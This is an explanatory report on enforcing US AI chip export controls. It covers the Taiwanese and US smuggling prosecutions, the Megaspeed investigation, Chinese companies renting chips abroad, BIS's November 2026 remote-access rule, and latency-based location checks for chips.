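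Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of two former employees.

### The law Taiwan used and why it acted

Exporting these servers from Taiwan to China is not directly illegal under Taiwanese law, although US rules still apply to them, according to *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026). That may help explain how 16 of them could go directly to China. Keelung prosecutors instead charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery (Taipei Times, 2026).

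Breach of trust applies to people who manage someone else's affairs and betray that duty for gain, so the companies' internal rules are important. Prosecutors say the accused employees fully understood the strict controls that Nvidia and Supermicro had placed on exports to China. On this theory, the defendants harmed companies they worked for or deceived, so a Taiwanese court can convict them without deciding whether anyone broke American export law. Singapore's prosecutors took a similar approach when they charged Aperia's executives with fraud.

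The ninth defendant faces a separate charge over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) identifies the distributor as Albatron and says that prosecutors charged three people under the Securities and Exchange Act with draining its assets. At least two of the eight export defendants therefore seem to face that charge too.

These ordinary criminal provisions might not cover a trader who sent servers to China without forging papers or betraying an employer. The penalties are also lower than in the United States, where Liaw could receive 20 years on the most serious count alone. Taiwanese prosecutors want the five-year maximum for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, though TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* reports requests of up to six years.

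Taiwan's decision to prosecute was a significant change because the island is central to the supply chain. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, and the servers in the New York case passed through Supermicro's Taiwanese facilities. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) describes the Keelung case as an independent investigation that Taiwan opened after the March charges against Liaw, and says that Washington was working closely with Taiwan to keep Nvidia's chips from China. The timing suggests that the American case prompted Taiwan to act, though customs officers had also found the 56 servers, which gave prosecutors physical evidence that most investigations of this trade lack.

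On June 29 investigators searched Albatron, Chief Telecom and Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, according to 王 (2026), in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*. They questioned the Nvidia manager on July 24 and searched his office and home. A judge approved his detention, bringing the number of people in custody to seven, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). Prosecutors filed the indictment a month later.

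Prosecutors charged Flying Tiger's president, surnamed Chen, but when they issued the indictment they were still looking for another man surnamed Chen who was in charge of the company, Focus Taiwan reported. The charges against the eight export defendants were still pending in early December 2026.

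## The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, reportedly imported more Nvidia hardware than any other company in Southeast Asia, and about 50,000 of its GPUs are unaccounted for. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, but on December 8, 2026, they accused a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of conspiring to send servers to China on its behalf, and added him to the case against Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw.

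### A new company with $4.6 billion of imports

Megaspeed dates from 2023. According to Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), CNN traced it to an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary that became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. C4ADS notes that Bloomberg and The New York Times put the company's imports of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion. That is almost twice what Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case, spent on servers.

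A cloud company needs GPUs to rent out, and US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent them, so large purchases by such a company are not suspicious in themselves. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers and that Nvidia's directory still listed it as an official cloud partner in November 2026.

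### The 50,000 missing GPUs

The suspicion arises partly because Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs number about 50,000, or 37% of the total. If the $4.6 billion paid for all 136,000, each GPU cost about $34,000 on average, including the rest of the server, and the missing ones were worth around $1.7 billion.

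Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might the timing of the counts. The import records cover several years, while Nvidia's count from a one-day site visit would leave out GPUs that arrived later or were still in transit. If the imports were spread evenly over 2023 to 2025, about 3,800 GPUs would have arrived each month, and timing alone would explain the gap only if the count missed 13 months of deliveries. But deliveries are rarely so even, and a cloud company opening a large data center may receive tens of thousands of GPUs within a few months.

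Some of the GPUs may have been in storage. Fifty thousand would fill 6,250 standard eight-GPU servers, about three times the 2,107 units that Supermicro's auditors counted in Company-1's three warehouses. Delays in construction or power supply can leave servers in boxes, but a rental company earns nothing from idle chips, so it has a strong incentive to install them quickly.

Nvidia may also have missed some sites. Megaspeed could have placed servers in other companies' data centers, or sold some to another company in the region. In November 2026 BIS blacklisted several related firms, including Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia and Swiftdata in Singapore. A count limited to sites in Megaspeed's name could have excluded theirs. Import records can also count a server twice if its owner moves it between countries.

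These explanations could overlap, and together they might cover most of the gap. But the true gap could be larger than 50,000, because the import figure is a minimum and some of the machines Nvidia counted could have been replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. The best test would be to match the serial numbers of imported GPUs with those in running machines.

US officials have inspected Megaspeed at least once, in June 2025, when BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) disclosed the visit but not what the agents found. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The investigation suggests that the visit did not settle officials' concerns, but it does not imply that the agents found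 GPUs missing, since officials may have been more worried about the company's customers or owners.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says no verifiable evidence supports the press reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The company said Alice Huang left in August 2025, two months after the interview. A list of the 50,000 GPUs' locations would be a much better answer than a general denial, but Megaspeed's lawyers may not want it to publish one during a criminal investigation.

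Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to the company. In July, Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of diversion. That could be consistent with the listing, because a supplier can cut off a customer as a precaution when investigators start asking about it. But Nvidia knew when it made the statement that the government was investigating one of its largest customers in the region.

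### Who owns Megaspeed

C4ADS examined corporate records and found a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls a company, often through several other companies.

The legality of the purchases could depend on who owns Megaspeed, because the license requirement for companies headquartered in China also covers those whose ultimate parent is based there. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is based in China, its imports could have broken US law even if every GPU stayed in Southeast Asia. Chinese shareholders alone would not trigger the requirement.

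The clearest public link is to 7Road, a Chinese video-game company. Bot Mutiny reports that BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, which fits CNN's account of Megaspeed as a former gaming subsidiary. This shows where the business came from, but not who controls it now. CNN also quoted the view that it is "incredibly hard" to look at the company and not see a Chinese state-sponsored network, but its origins and complicated ownership structure are weak evidence for that conclusion.

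C4ADS writes only that the owners "may have ties" to China, which could mean anything from citizenship or a past job to acting for the state. Ownership records also cannot show where a GPU is. C4ADS took its $4.6 billion figure for the imports from the two news organizations and did not independently confirm it.

Alibaba's connection is equally unclear. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the seven companies that BIS blacklisted in November 2026, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS listed the companies together, which suggests that it sees a connection, but its rule does not name Apex's parent or accuse Apex of a particular transaction.

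### Seventeen months from inspection to blacklist

BIS announced the listing on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Anyone sending the seven companies items covered by US export rules now needs a license, which BIS will normally refuse. Nvidia's ban applied only to Nvidia's sales, while the Entity List also binds server makers, distributors and foreign resellers. Neither measure removes the GPUs that Megaspeed already has.

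BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were involved in diversion or would become involved. It did not assert that any diversion had occurred, and it did not have to prove a crime. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, makes listing decisions and does not have to notify companies in advance.

Several accounts of the delay rely on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from news reports, cites a New York Times report about Nvidia's contact with BIS staff in August 2025. Nvidia's general counsel allegedly emailed the staff and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded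 the emails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book."

A company's lawyer can reasonably contact investigators who have requested its records. This contact was more sensitive because Kessler's agency was investigating a major Nvidia customer while also deciding on Nvidia's export licenses. The account does not show that Kessler protected Megaspeed, and his reported instruction suggests he did not.

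Later in 2025, Commerce reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to wait to avoid disrupting a criminal investigation. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for delaying the listing, since Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the June visit. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively.

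Singapore is conducting its own investigation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" for getting around American controls. ChinaTechNews reports that Singapore had earlier investigated Alice Huang and found no basis for further prosecution because the chips were only in transit to other countries. Singapore's prosecutors would need evidence of an offense under local law, such as the fraud they allege against Aperia's executives.

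Wong said Singapore was seeking more information from the United States. It had first asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker, and later said it had received "limited information or assistance." By then the two countries had inspected Megaspeed together.

### Inquiries in Congress and changes at Nvidia

On November 4, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to attend a closed briefing on how far US national security had been "placed at risk." Eight days later, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

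According to The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Return*, Huang resigned on November 12 after acknowledging an affair, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The relationship is relevant to the investigation because CNBC identified Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, as a woman he had an affair with. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

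On November 30 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to both the chief executive and the board, EconoTimes reports. The officer could therefore raise concerns about a large customer directly with the board. Jensen Huang was due to appear at a House session on December 1 and a December 3 Senate hearing on export controls. Nvidia faces a shareholder lawsuit that cites statements related to Megaspeed.

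### The charges against Shao

The December indictment links Megaspeed to a prosecution already under way. Prosecutors now say Shao conspired with Liaw and Steven Chang, the Supermicro manager in Taiwan whom they charged in March. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges the defendants diverted "significant quantities" of American technology to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

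Shao allegedly paid for servers containing Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China. Prosecutors say he placed orders through companies he controlled to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

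This allegation is much more serious than the one behind the Entity List decision two weeks earlier, when BIS cited only a risk of diversion. Prosecutors now allege that shipments for Megaspeed and its customers went to China. The allegation is unproved, and the charge against Shao does not make clear how much Megaspeed's current managers knew.

Supermicro has said that Megaspeed was never its customer. This could be true even if the charges are also true, because Supermicro's sales records would name Shao's companies if they placed the orders. The harder question for Supermicro is whether its staff knew who the servers were for. Prosecutors accuse two of its former senior people of conspiring with Shao.

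The use of other companies' names also makes it hard to connect the charges with the 50,000 missing GPUs. If Shao's companies bought servers and sent them straight to China, those servers may never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports, in which case they would be additional to the 50,000. If Megaspeed imported the servers first, their GPUs could be among the 50,000. Prosecutors could prove every charge against Shao without explaining what happened to the rest of Megaspeed's GPUs.

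Shao faces three conspiracy counts, covering export violations, smuggling and defrauding the United States, with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. The Justice Department describes him and Chang as fugitives, so a court may not hear the case against either soon. Evidence about Megaspeed could still come out when prosecutors try Liaw, who is due in court on May 3, 2027. Willy Sun could be a witness, since his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes.

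## Renting restricted chips outside China

Chinese customers could have used Megaspeed's GPUs over the internet even if the chips all stayed in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies rented restricted chips this way in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and even the United States, sometimes thousands at a time. Such rentals were generally legal until November 19, 2026, when a BIS rule restricting large ones took effect.

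### Why renting was legal

US export rules control goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents H100s in a Malaysian data center receives none of these. It uploads data and code, then downloads the results. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

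The Chinese customer would have needed a license to buy the H100s, but the data center's Malaysian owner did not, because it was not a Chinese company and Malaysia was not a restricted destination. The customer could also take the model it trained back to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights, but BIS never enforced it.

Some rentals to Chinese customers could still be restricted. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a data center would train models for Chinese companies and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sanctions law barred dealings with some customers altogether. In countries where the chips already needed a license, such as the United Arab Emirates, BIS could require limits on Chinese customers as a condition of approval.

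Lawyers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now disagree about whether some past deals were legal. BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that exporting advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a license. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable." Wiley Rein reads the old controls as not barring data centers from providing remote access.

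The word "for" could matter a great deal. The 2009 opinion covered the computing service, so the earlier shipment of the chips to the data center is still open to argument. If an operator bought 2,000 GPUs to fill a single Chinese customer's order, BIS could argue that the seller had exported them for that customer. The argument would be much weaker against a general cloud company that bought chips first and found Chinese users later. BIS would also have to explain why it let large, publicly reported deals go ahead for years.

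### What Chinese companies rented

Some early rentals were small. In August 2024, Reuters reported on Chinese tender documents in which at least 11 organizations sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), less than the gray-market price of one H100, on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to A100s and H100s. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented on a larger scale. The Information reported in June 2024 that it was renting H100s from Oracle inside the United States.

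In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there, through a company registered in Malaysia with local directors. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and planned to take the finished model back to China. Carrying the drives avoided a slow and conspicuous transfer over the internet.

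In November 2025 the same newspaper traced a set of Blackwell servers to a data center in Jakarta. The server maker Aivres had sold 32 racks, each with 72 GPUs, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to a large share of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on the largest of these deals, in which ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

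| User | Location | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 2,400, at eight per server | 2,400 if they were H100s |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | 5,200 |
| Tencent | Japan | Up to 15,000 | Up to 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 82,000 |

The conversions treat every Blackwell chip as a B200, which has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed. The four deals total at most 124,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. Two-thirds of the 124,000 depends on ByteDance's plan.

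The sum is a poor guide to total rented capacity because it includes only deals that reporters found and could size. Renters don't have to file customs declarations, and those outside the public sector don't have to publish tenders. Even the US government seems to have lacked a good overview. In August 2026, the enforcement arm of BIS was still compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Total rented capacity could plausibly be several times the 124,000 H100e in the table, but these deals are not enough to establish a figure.

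### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department made the first serious proposal, a know-your-customer rule that would have identified renters without stopping them. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it. The rule would not have covered an independent Malaysian company renting out its own servers, which is how several of the largest known deals worked.

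Congress considered a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to American chips over a network as it controls their shipment. The House passed one version in 2024, which died in the Senate, and another in January 2026, which had not become law by mid-November. Supporters thought the bill was necessary because BIS's powers had developed around the movement of physical goods. Stanciuc notes that it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud computing at all.

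Chinese progress in AI added to the pressure. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Such remote use was generally legal at the time. The official had not coordinated the statement with Commerce, which had shelved its own draft rules. BIS began its review a few days later.

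By November, Commerce was also facing reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that a rule could help the department answer its critics. The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, which suggests that the White House had lost patience with Commerce. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the rule came out just as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

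### How the data-center control works

BIS continued to regulate the chips, which avoided the question of whether it can regulate a computing service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that will provide significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This requirement applies worldwide. The rule separately requires a license for nearly all shipments of these chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

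"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above the threshold | Eight-GPU servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

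All four rentals in the earlier table would exceed the threshold. The smallest would be about three times the threshold if the chips were H100s, and ByteDance's plan would be 108 times the threshold.

A company can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek said it trained R1 on 512 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s and so total about 8.1 million TPP. A company could rent that much today without triggering the control. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek reported using for V3, the model R1 was built on, would total 32 million. DeepSeek said training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or just under two months on its own cluster. The same training would take about five months on 757 chips, the most a company could rent without triggering the control. That delay would hurt a company trying to keep up with American developers, and leading models in 2026 probably need far more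 computing power than V3 did.

The threshold also applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users' requests. The control is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use of finished models.

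A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. ByteDance's Singapore office therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, which should include renting through a middleman. Data centers and chip exporters must look into who owns or controls their customers. The Malaysian company that the engineers' employer used to rent its servers would have been a difficult case, because it was registered locally and had local directors.

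The control still applies after a chip's first sale. If a data center buys GPUs for Malaysian customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for the change, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Suppliers also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

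BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. The exemption matters most to companies like ByteDance, whose TikTok feed depends on recommendations. It could also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because GPUs that rank videos can also train a language model, and cloud operators often know little about what their customers are computing.

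Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule need a license to continue, and have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." This penalty is weaker than a ban, probably because the chips have already arrived and BIS has no new shipment to block. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has finished buying.

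BIS will judge license applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to sending a B200 to China. The rule could therefore work as a near-total ban or as a system for supervising rentals, depending on how many licenses BIS grants. It is an interim final rule, meaning it takes effect before the public comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

### The arguments over rental

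People who want to keep rental legal can point out that a rented chip is much easier to watch than a smuggled one, because it sits in a known building and its owner has contracts, invoices and a business to protect. The United States can do almost nothing about a smuggled server once it is in China, but a government that changes its mind about a rental can have the operator cut off the customer and rent the chip to someone else.

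Rental also brings in money for Nvidia and for data centers in countries friendly to the United States. It keeps Chinese developers working with American chips and software when they might otherwise buy Huawei's. Banning rental could push some customers back to smugglers.

The main objection is that cutting off access does not undo the training a customer has already done. A company that rents 36,000 B200s for six months can keep the resulting models forever. The export controls are meant to limit China's ability to train powerful models, so it hardly matters whether the chips are in Johor or Shenzhen. If a Chinese company can use the chips for whatever it likes, the ban on owning them mostly makes using them more expensive and less convenient.

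In practice, the US government also had little visibility into these rentals. Before November 2026, US rules did not generally require a Malaysian data center to tell the government who its customers were. Nearly four years after the first controls, BIS was still working out which countries the rentals took place in. Large foreign clusters can also provide cover for smuggling by giving a buyer a plausible reason to order thousands of GPUs, as in the alleged smuggling of Blackwells to DeepSeek.

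Visibility and revocability are good reasons to prefer rental to smuggling, but they support licensed rental much better than unregulated rental. Until November, it was doubtful that BIS could revoke access. The revenue argument depends more on what Chinese companies would do if they couldn't rent. If they would train less, the United States would lose some sales but get the restriction it wanted. If they could replace most of the capacity with domestic or smuggled chips, it would lose the sales and the oversight for little benefit.

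### Early effects

Companies started adjusting before the rule came out. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), published on November 3, said Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nine days later, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), the story relied on three unnamed people, who said the companies feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass.

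Once the rule was in force, some sellers went further than it required. They told neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power, that they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity was going to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC. The rule would allow a neocloud to rent 700 H100s to a Chinese startup, but a seller gains little from such a customer and could face penalties if the rental grew, so it is safer to refuse them all. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each needs before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which describes a report in The Information.

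Thousands of B300s went up for sale within a week, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reseller GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule. Some Asian data centers looked for American tenants instead. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute as saying they were "trying to broker" this capacity "into the US." If the surplus servers go to American cloud companies, the rule has moved computing power away from China, but if they go to brokers who ship to Shenzhen, it has turned legal rentals into smuggled goods.

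The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. That is modest for a market that had just lost some of its largest customers, and it suggests that other buyers wanted much of the capacity. But the full effect would not have been visible by early December, because part of that month came before the rule and existing Chinese customers could stay until February.

Alibaba warned on November 19 that the rule could affect some of its data-center expansion abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba already needed a license to receive restricted chips anywhere in the world, so the rule would probably affect it through capacity that other companies own. The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures.

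## Inspections, tracking and the movement of routes

Enforcing the ban on selling advanced chips to China and the new limits on renting them out abroad depends on knowing where the chips are. Sellers, customs officers, inspectors and informants each see part of a shipment's journey, but hardly anyone checks on a chip after delivery. Congress may soon require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

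### How investigators find diverted chips

Sellers make the first check. US rules require exporters to trace their products down the supply chain to the end users, and BIS has told them which warning signs to look for in resellers and distributors. C4ADS says that enforcement gaps remain and that closing the remaining routes would take stronger, consistently enforced checks on these intermediaries. Grunewald and Fist want chip companies to screen buyers more carefully, demand the same of their distributors, and report to BIS on what they have done.

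Customs data can also help BIS detect smuggling. Exporters file a declaration when goods leave the United States, and BIS staff use shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to choose shipments for inspection. A false description can defeat this screening, as when Hao Global's GPUs left the country declared as "adapters." A re-export from Malaysia to China doesn't normally produce a US declaration. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. A smuggler could still lie, but BIS would know the last declared owner of a missing chip.

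Several of the known cases, including the one in Singapore, began with tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Grunewald and Fist want a similar program for export violations. They think several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. At the commission's rates, an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty.

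A share of the penalty would be a strong incentive for a warehouse worker or a sales manager to report smuggling, but the government has to collect the penalty first. Hao Global had almost no assets, so rewards would work best against established server makers and distributors. Senators introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025, but it is not among the three chip bills that Congress is considering for the annual defense bill.

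### What BIS can inspect

BIS polices thousands of kinds of goods, from aircraft parts to chipmaking equipment, with a small staff. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). In July, Kessler gave Congress the enforcement figures and said his officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
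|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

A Senate committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million in 2027, but it is not law (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). In September, the House passed a stopgap measure to fund the government only until December 11 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026).

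BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), so the number has already roughly doubled if Kessler's 25 officials do the same job. But money may not be the only problem. The congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, yet the agency had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, and the rest were post-shipment verifications. Twelve officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 each, which is between two and three a week. The total covers all controlled goods, and BIS does not say how many checks involved AI chips.

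The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. In 2024 BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a check, or about one in 10,000. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection.

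The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved over the five years were still open in its tracking system. Inspectors had never carried out 23 of the 99, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS staff had not put a Chinese party with an unsatisfactory result on the agency's watch list, and in five they had not opened an investigative lead. The tracking system can't alert supervisors to overdue checks, and managers learned about the overdue ones from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

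The audit did not cover Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, the countries smugglers usually list as the chips' destination. But the same agency has to follow up on checks there, and a lost file would help smugglers in those countries just as much.

BIS's penalties, counting criminal as well as civil cases, rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler cited the increase as proof of much stronger enforcement. The three big settlements he described involved chipmaking equipment, chip-design software and car electronics. For AI chips, his example was the indictment of Liaw and two others in the Supermicro case. A shell company, unlike a large company with a reputation and assets, usually can't pay settlements like these.

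### Measuring distance by delay

Software could check a chip's location every day, more often than an inspector could visit a data center. The usual proposal for such checks relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key that never leaves it. A trusted server at a known address, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

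Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose that a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 8 milliseconds:

200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km

A chip that answers a signal from Singapore within 8 milliseconds over fiber is at most 800 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber. Even if a smuggler built a radio link, on which signals travel at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,200 kilometers away, less than half the distance to Shenzhen.

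A relay doesn't help the smuggler. A computer in Singapore could receive the random number, but it would have to send the number to the chip in Shenzhen for signing and wait for the answer, and the delay would show that the chip was farther away. To avoid this delay, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip, which is difficult if the manufacturer has protected it well.

The test can show that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. Congested networks and indirect cables add delay, so a reply after 30 milliseconds is consistent with a chip in Shenzhen or with one in Johor on a bad connection. Computing the signature also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the maximum possible distance. Landmarks also have to be close to the data centers. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark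 there can rule out China only if the reply arrives in under two milliseconds.

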